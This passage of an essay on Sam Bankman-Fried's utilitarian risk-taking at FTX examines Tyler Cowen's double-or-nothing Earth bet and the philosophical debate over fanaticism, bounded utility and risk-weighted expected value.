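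Ellison's testimony later that year supported Ord. Fortune (2023) reported that on her second day she told the court Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian. She said he did not think the usual utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing worked, and that the only rule he thought mattered was to do whatever produced the most utility. This connects his philosophy with the fraud more than the coin does. A person can be risk-neutral about welfare and still refuse to steal, but someone who has also given up the rule against stealing will refrain only if he estimates that stealing would produce less utility.

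A few days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried sent the journalist Kelsey Piper messages that he thought were off the record. He had previously said that people should not do unethical things for the greater good, but he now told Piper that this was "not true" and just a public relations answer, and that the ethics was mostly a "front". If the front was his respect for ordinary moral rules, he was the naive utilitarian Ord described. But if it was his altruism as a whole, the philosophy was a cover for ambition and explains very little. Prosecutors used both readings, accusing him of "unmatched greed and hubris" and also arguing that he might "feel compelled" by his beliefs to commit fraud again.

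William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and had advised Bankman-Fried's foundation, rejected the idea that expected value reasoning had led Bankman-Fried to fraud. He argued that the fraud had very negative expected value and did not look like a calculated plan. An honest calculation would have shown that exposure would ruin customers, wipe out the money for charity and disgrace the causes Bankman-Fried wanted to help.

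A rough calculation suggests that MacAskill is right about the expected value. Suppose, generously, that the $3 billion of venture investments had an expected profit of $3 billion. Early in 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion. If the investments raised the chance of losing FTX by ten percentage points, the expected loss was $3.2 billion, more than the expected profit. This leaves out the harm to customers, employees and grantees, which a utilitarian has to count. Bankman-Fried could have justified the decision by expected value only if he thought the investments made a collapse just slightly more likely, and Ellison's analysis gave him little reason to think so.

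But a person who calculates badly can still arrive at an action with negative expected value, and Kaplan assumed this had happened when he spoke of a bad bet. Bankman-Fried asked for an analysis of the venture investments and discussed it with Ellison before he decided, which makes it hard to believe that he never weighed the risk. But the analysis was about whether Alameda could repay its loans, and no one has produced a document in which he weighed the gains from using deposits against the chance and consequences of exposure. On this evidence, he calculated some of the risks and ignored others. MacAskill's argument is strongest against the claim that Bankman-Fried planned the fraud from the start as a bet for the good of the world.

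By the summer of 2022, desperation could also explain Bankman-Fried's behavior, and more simply than his philosophy could. In June, a spreadsheet showed that Alameda was using $13 billion of customers' money. A man who owes far more than he can repay has a selfish reason to keep gambling, because a win might save him and another loss makes little difference to him. Bankrupt traders with no interest in philosophy also keep gambling for this reason. In September 2022 Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, told Bankman-Fried on the balcony of his penthouse that he was worried about the shortfall, and asked him to stop spending. Bankman-Fried sent $45 million to one investment firm that day and $250 million to another later in the month. We cannot learn much about his philosophy from these double-or-nothing-like decisions, because desperation would have produced them too. The decision of fall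 2021 is more informative, since he could still have turned the investments down and reduced Alameda's debts.

Singh and Ellison were also effective altruists, and Ellison had endorsed double-or-nothing coin flips on her blog. Both took part in the fraud but warned Bankman-Fried against making it worse. So believing in effective altruism, or even liking risky bets in theory, was not enough to make someone want to continue the fraud. If his attitude to risk did contribute, it was probably because he discounted warning signs that frightened people who shared most of his ideas.

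Bankman-Fried still maintains that he is innocent, and in October 2026 he told The Economist that FTX had suffered "a run on the bank". His petition to the Supreme Court says that he gave up assets to repay customers. By July 2026 the bankruptcy estate had scheduled payments that would bring most customers with approved claims to 105 percent of what they were owed, EconoTimes reports. This figure makes the outcome look better for customers than it was, because the estate values each claim at crypto prices on the day of the bankruptcy. Prosecutors gave the example of a customer named Julliard, who had a claim for $52,000 in place of three bitcoins that would have been worth about $180,000 by March 2024. Customers also went years without their savings, and even a good result would not show that the gamble had been worth taking.

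Someone could accept Cowen's bet and still think it wrong to break a promise to customers by taking their deposits. Nobody in the thought experiment lies about where the money is. But the bet resembles the fraud, and differs from gambling with one's own fortune, in that the player stakes the lives of billions of people without asking them. Someone who does not object to this in a hypothetical case may be less troubled than most people by risking other people's money in a real one.

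The bets also differ because Cowen told Bankman-Fried the exact odds, while at FTX he had to estimate them himself. A risk-neutral person accepts any bet that seems to have positive expected value, however small the margin, so slightly overestimating the odds can lead him into a bad one. In Cowen's game, a player who believes his chance of winning is 51 percent when it is really 49 percent stakes the world on a bet with an expected value of 0.98 Earths. Bankman-Fried himself had raised this doubt with Cowen before setting it aside.

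## Whether the bet can be refused consistently

Cowen's hypothetical fixes the odds and the prize, so a player cannot refuse the bet because she might have misjudged them. She has to object to ranking options by expected value, or deny that a second Earth is worth as much as the first. Philosophers have worked out what each objection implies, and the implications are often harder to accept than refusing the bet.

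### One flip and a long run of flips

A single flip has a 51 percent chance of success, which nobody thinks is too small to count. A player can refuse it only if she gives extra weight to bad outcomes or thinks two Earths are less than 1.96 times as good as one. But all the value of a plan to flip a hundred times depends on a chance of about 6 in 10³⁰. Preferring such a plan to a safe Earth is close to fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, however tiny, a chance of some larger finite good at that probability is better. Anyone who is risk-neutral and thinks value has no ceiling is a fanatic, since a large enough prize makes up for any such probability. But a fanatic need not be risk-neutral, and someone who rejects fanaticism can still take the first flip.

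William MacAskill drew a similar distinction when Cowen put the bet to him on 7 July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), Cowen told him that Bankman-Fried had said yes and wanted to bite the bullet, which overstates Bankman-Fried's answer. Cowen and MacAskill would both refuse the bet. MacAskill's intuition was that value has very rapidly diminishing returns, and he would not trade one galaxy full of bliss for an even chance of 20 billion of them.

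MacAskill was not satisfied with his own answer. He suspected that expected value theory goes wrong for tiny probabilities of vast prizes, but Cowen's bet involves no tiny probability. He said that anyone refusing a nearly even flip would have to argue that the future is already close to the upper bound of value, and he guessed that this would be hard to defend. Cowen called the response ad hoc and proposed that utilitarian reasoning stops working at very large scales. MacAskill asked whether it stops at a thousand lives, a million or a billion.

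MacAskill added that he gives some weight to several moral views, so he would need much better odds to take the bet. Cowen offered him a 90% chance of winning each round, played 200 times. The chance that the world survives all 200 rounds is about 7 in 10 billion. MacAskill admitted he had expected this reply.

### The devil's offers

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a game with even better odds. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering trades that each multiply the prize by ten and cut its probability by 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and he dies that night.

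Every trade seems to improve the ticket. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the last ticket is better than the first. Whatever the exact numbers, as long as some larger prize always makes up for a tiny drop in probability, the devil can get from certainty to any probability above zero in a finite number of trades.

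Every theory must therefore accept the last ticket, reject one of the trades however large the new prize is, or give up transitivity. The first option is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness), and the second is timidity. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the argument, Francis suggests that timidity is hardest to accept when the tickets save other people's lives. Each trade then makes the expected number of lives saved almost ten times greater, and a rescuer who declines has to explain why a 0.1 percent drop in the chance of success outweighs that.

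Cowen's offers are much less generous than the devil's, since he takes away almost half the probability and only doubles the prize. A player can refuse all of Cowen's flips and accept all of the devil's trades, so turning Cowen down does not make her timid. She must be timid, or have intransitive preferences, only if she wants to resist every such sequence, whatever the prizes.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly set intransitivity aside. Intransitive preferences would let a player in Cowen's game consider each extra flip an improvement and still prefer no flips to a hundred. But she would pay a little for each additional flip and pay again to cancel them all, leaving her where she began with less money. Intransitivity also would not stop her from flipping if she decided one flip at a time, because she would consider each flip an improvement.

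### A ceiling on value

Bounded utility, the assumption that value has a ceiling, is the most natural way to be timid. Suppose that *x* Earths are worth *x*/(*x* + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A player with one Earth has a value of 0.00990 and can expect 0.51 × 2/102 = 0.01000 from a flip, so she accepts. With two Earths she has 0.01961 and can expect 0.01962, so she narrowly accepts again. With four she has 0.03846 and can expect only 0.03778, so she stops. She has a 26 percent chance of getting that far.

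She would refuse even the first flip if the ceiling were lower. With *c* in place of 100, she flips only while she has fewer than *c*/49 Earths, so she refuses from the start if one Earth is worth more than 2 percent of the maximum. MacAskill therefore conceded too much when he said that the world would have to be close to the upper bound. His claim fits Cowen's 90/10 offer better. A player with this kind of utility function would refuse a single flip at those odds only if she thought one Earth was worth more than 80 percent of the maximum.

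The ceiling also has strange effects, because it applies to everything of value in the universe. Suppose the player with *c* = 100 learns that there are a million flourishing Earths in distant galaxies, which the game cannot affect. Her own stakes are small compared with that total, so she becomes almost risk-neutral about them. Although her bet is unchanged, she now flips 15 times instead of twice, which leaves our Earth with about a 4 in 100,000 chance of surviving. Beckstead and Thomas show that the verdicts of every timid theory depend in some such way on what happens in remote places and times, provided that good things still count when they happen far away.

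They also give an example of how cautious a person near the maximum becomes. Suppose 10 billion extra years of happy life would bring someone extremely close to the maximum, and a fair coin gives her those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. She would have to refuse a trade that raised the years on heads to 10⁸⁰ but added one second of misery on tails. MacAskill's intuition about the galaxies is similar, which may be why he did not want to build a theory on it.

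A ceiling on value doesn't rule out bets on long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was wonderful too. If they are right, the world is so close to the maximum that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it could be better to help only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a horrible past is true, because the world would then be far below the maximum and help could add much more value.

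### Extra weight on bad outcomes

Even without a ceiling on utility, a player can refuse the bet by being averse to risk itself. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a gamble that pays a prize with probability *p* and otherwise nothing is worth *r*(*p*) times the prize's utility, where the function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². The first flip is then worth 0.51² × 2 ≈ 0.52, compared with 1 for declining, so she refuses it. She refuses later flips for the same reason, however many Earths she has.

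This is the cleanest way to turn down Cowen's original offer, and it fits the common reaction that 51 percent is not good enough. But whether she refuses depends on the size of the prize. If Cowen offered to quadruple the Earth, she would value each flip at 0.51² × 4 = 1.04 times what she already had and accept every one, like the risk-neutral player in the original game. She would also accept his 90/10 offer each time, since 0.9² × 2 = 1.62. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, the theory is still fanatical unless utility has a ceiling. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², she gives a one in a million chance a weight of one in a trillion, so she would give up a safe Earth for a one in a million chance of two trillion Earths.

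### Ignoring small chances

Nicolas Bernoulli's proposal to treat very small probabilities as zero avoids fanaticism. But suppose a player ignores every chance below one in a million. The chance of winning 20 flips in a row is 1.4 in a million, so she counts it, but she treats 21 flips as worthless. Among the plans she still counts, 20 flips has the highest expected value, so she considers it her best plan even though it will almost certainly destroy the world. If she wins all 20 and reconsiders, she has no objection under her rule to the next flip taken alone.

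The rule also depends on how finely she describes the outcomes. Two Earths could develop in countless ways, and each may have less than a one-in-a-million chance if she lists them separately. She would then ignore all of them and see no value in the first flip. Beckstead and Thomas fix this problem with what they call tail discounting. A person sets aside the best and worst results, up to a fixed probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties. With a cutoff of one in a million, the best plan in Cowen's game becomes 15 flips. But a person who follows tail discounting must prefer a chance of creating one life to a very slightly smaller chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives if the cutoff falls between the two chances.

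The number of flips each player accepts at Cowen's two sets of odds shows how differently the rules work:

| How the player evaluates the game | Flips at 51% | Flips at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, no ceiling | No limit | No limit |
| Ceiling, with value *x*/(*x* + 100) | 2 | 9 |
| Risk-weighted, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 0 | No limit |
| Ignores chances below one in a million and judges the whole plan | 20 | 131 |

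Only the player with a ceiling stops after a few flips in both games, and she stops only because of where the ceiling is.

### The case for accepting the bet

Defenders of the bet say our intuitions against it are unreliable, for different reasons with one flip than with many. For one flip, some effective altruists argue that people do not grasp what doubling means. The prize has to be worth as much as the whole world and its future. A second planet's worth of people might not be enough, but an end to aging and nearly all suffering might be, and many people would at least consider risking a great deal for that.

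The difficulty of imagining a world twice as good is a fair reason to distrust a quick refusal of the bet, but people may be just as bad at imagining the loss of every future life. The argument also gets weaker with each round. Someone who already has a near-perfect universe may find that nothing could make it twice as good. In that case value has a ceiling, and she should stop betting.

A long run of flips leaves only a tiny chance of winning, and *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Wilkinson argues that if people treat 1 percent as zero, their horror at fanaticism should not count for much.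 The evidence shows that people neglect chances they should care about, but it gives less reason to think that a chance of 6 in 10³⁰ should decide what happens to the Earth.

Wilkinson also answers the objection that we live only once and so can't rely on averages. He agrees that this has some force for a person choosing for herself, but argues that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, and with that many decisions even very unlikely bets eventually succeed. This reply doesn't apply to Cowen's game, because each round stakes everything that exists and a single loss leaves nobody to benefit from other bets.

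Wilkinson's main argument is that people who reject fanaticism have to accept something more absurd. Suppose someone thinks a certain long shot is no better than a safe option, but she is uncertain about something unrelated, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. When she adds that unknown amount of value to both options, the long shot can become at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. She should then prefer the long shot. Yet she knows that if archaeologists ever settled the question, she would go back to thinking the long shot no better, whatever they found.

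In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that fanatics have the same problem. Wilkinson's argument assumes that if nothing you could learn would make you prefer one option to another, you should not prefer it now. Suppose a fanatic compares two gambles like the St. Petersburg game, the second with slightly larger prizes. She prefers the second, but once she learns its prize, which is always finite, she would rather have the first. This violates the assumption, so Wilkinson's premises contradict his conclusion.

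Russell also criticizes the argument about distant galaxies. The argument assumes that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we add the same unaffected lives far away to both. Suppose a St. Petersburg game, *W*, pays out in happy lives (2, 4, 8 and so on). Two other lotteries have the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller, so *W* is better than either. Two copies of *W*, one here and one in a distant galaxy, should then be better than the two poorer lotteries together.

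But Russell links the poorer lotteries with an extra coin flip. If it lands heads, the first creates one life and the second creates 2*W* − 1. If it lands tails, they swap. Together they always create 2*W* lives, the same as two copies of *W*, so the supposedly better pair is no better. If only the number of happy lives matters, then what happens far away must sometimes affect which option is better, even for people who are not timid.

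This weakens the charge against timidity without removing it. Russell's proof needs lotteries with infinitely many possible results. If the principle about distant lives is restricted to gambles with finitely many results, it is consistent and still supports fanaticism. Any fixed number of rounds of Cowen's game has finitely many possible results, so a player who flips 15 times because of Earths she can't affect still has to explain why they should change her choice. Russell is unsure whether there is a good reason to believe the restricted principle without the general one, and he says he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

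### Gambles better than all their results

The infinite gambles that cause trouble for Wilkinson's argument also count against unbounded utility. A person with unbounded utilities values a ticket for the St. Petersburg game, with prizes in units of utility, above any finite prize. Every possible prize is finite, so however well her ticket does, she would swap the winnings for a new ticket. She thus violates the principle that an option better than every possible result of a gamble is better than the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that all fanatical views conflict with this principle or with a more basic one, that an option certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, add that a person with unbounded utilities cannot give the game any value that an actual outcome could have. People with bounded utilities avoid these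 problems.

Toby Ord thinks we should not put a ceiling on utility just to avoid infinities. A ceiling changes what we value even in finite cases, because an extra happy life must count for less the more happy lives there are. Ord prefers to keep utilities unbounded and use hyperreal numbers to value infinite gambles. He admits that a St. Petersburg ticket is still worth more than any prize it can yield, and his best guess is that we should give up the principle that rules this out in infinite cases. He also accepts that his theory is fanatical, since any ordinary probability of an infinitely valuable outcome outweighs every finite good.

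His method helps somewhat with Cowen's game because it can rank plans that leave the stopping point to chance, which ordinary arithmetic cannot. Stopping after each win with a probability of half a percent is worth infinitely more than stopping with a probability of 1 percent, because its expected payoff grows faster as the prizes get larger. But there is still no best plan, because any probability above zero can be improved on by choosing a smaller one.

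Ord suspects that any answer to fanaticism lies in how much morality can demand of us. He suggests that an option can be better without being required, so a person may be permitted to choose a worse one. On this view, someone could agree with Bankman-Fried that flipping has the higher expected value and still decline. A strict Benthamite could not, because on that view the right action is always the one with the best result.
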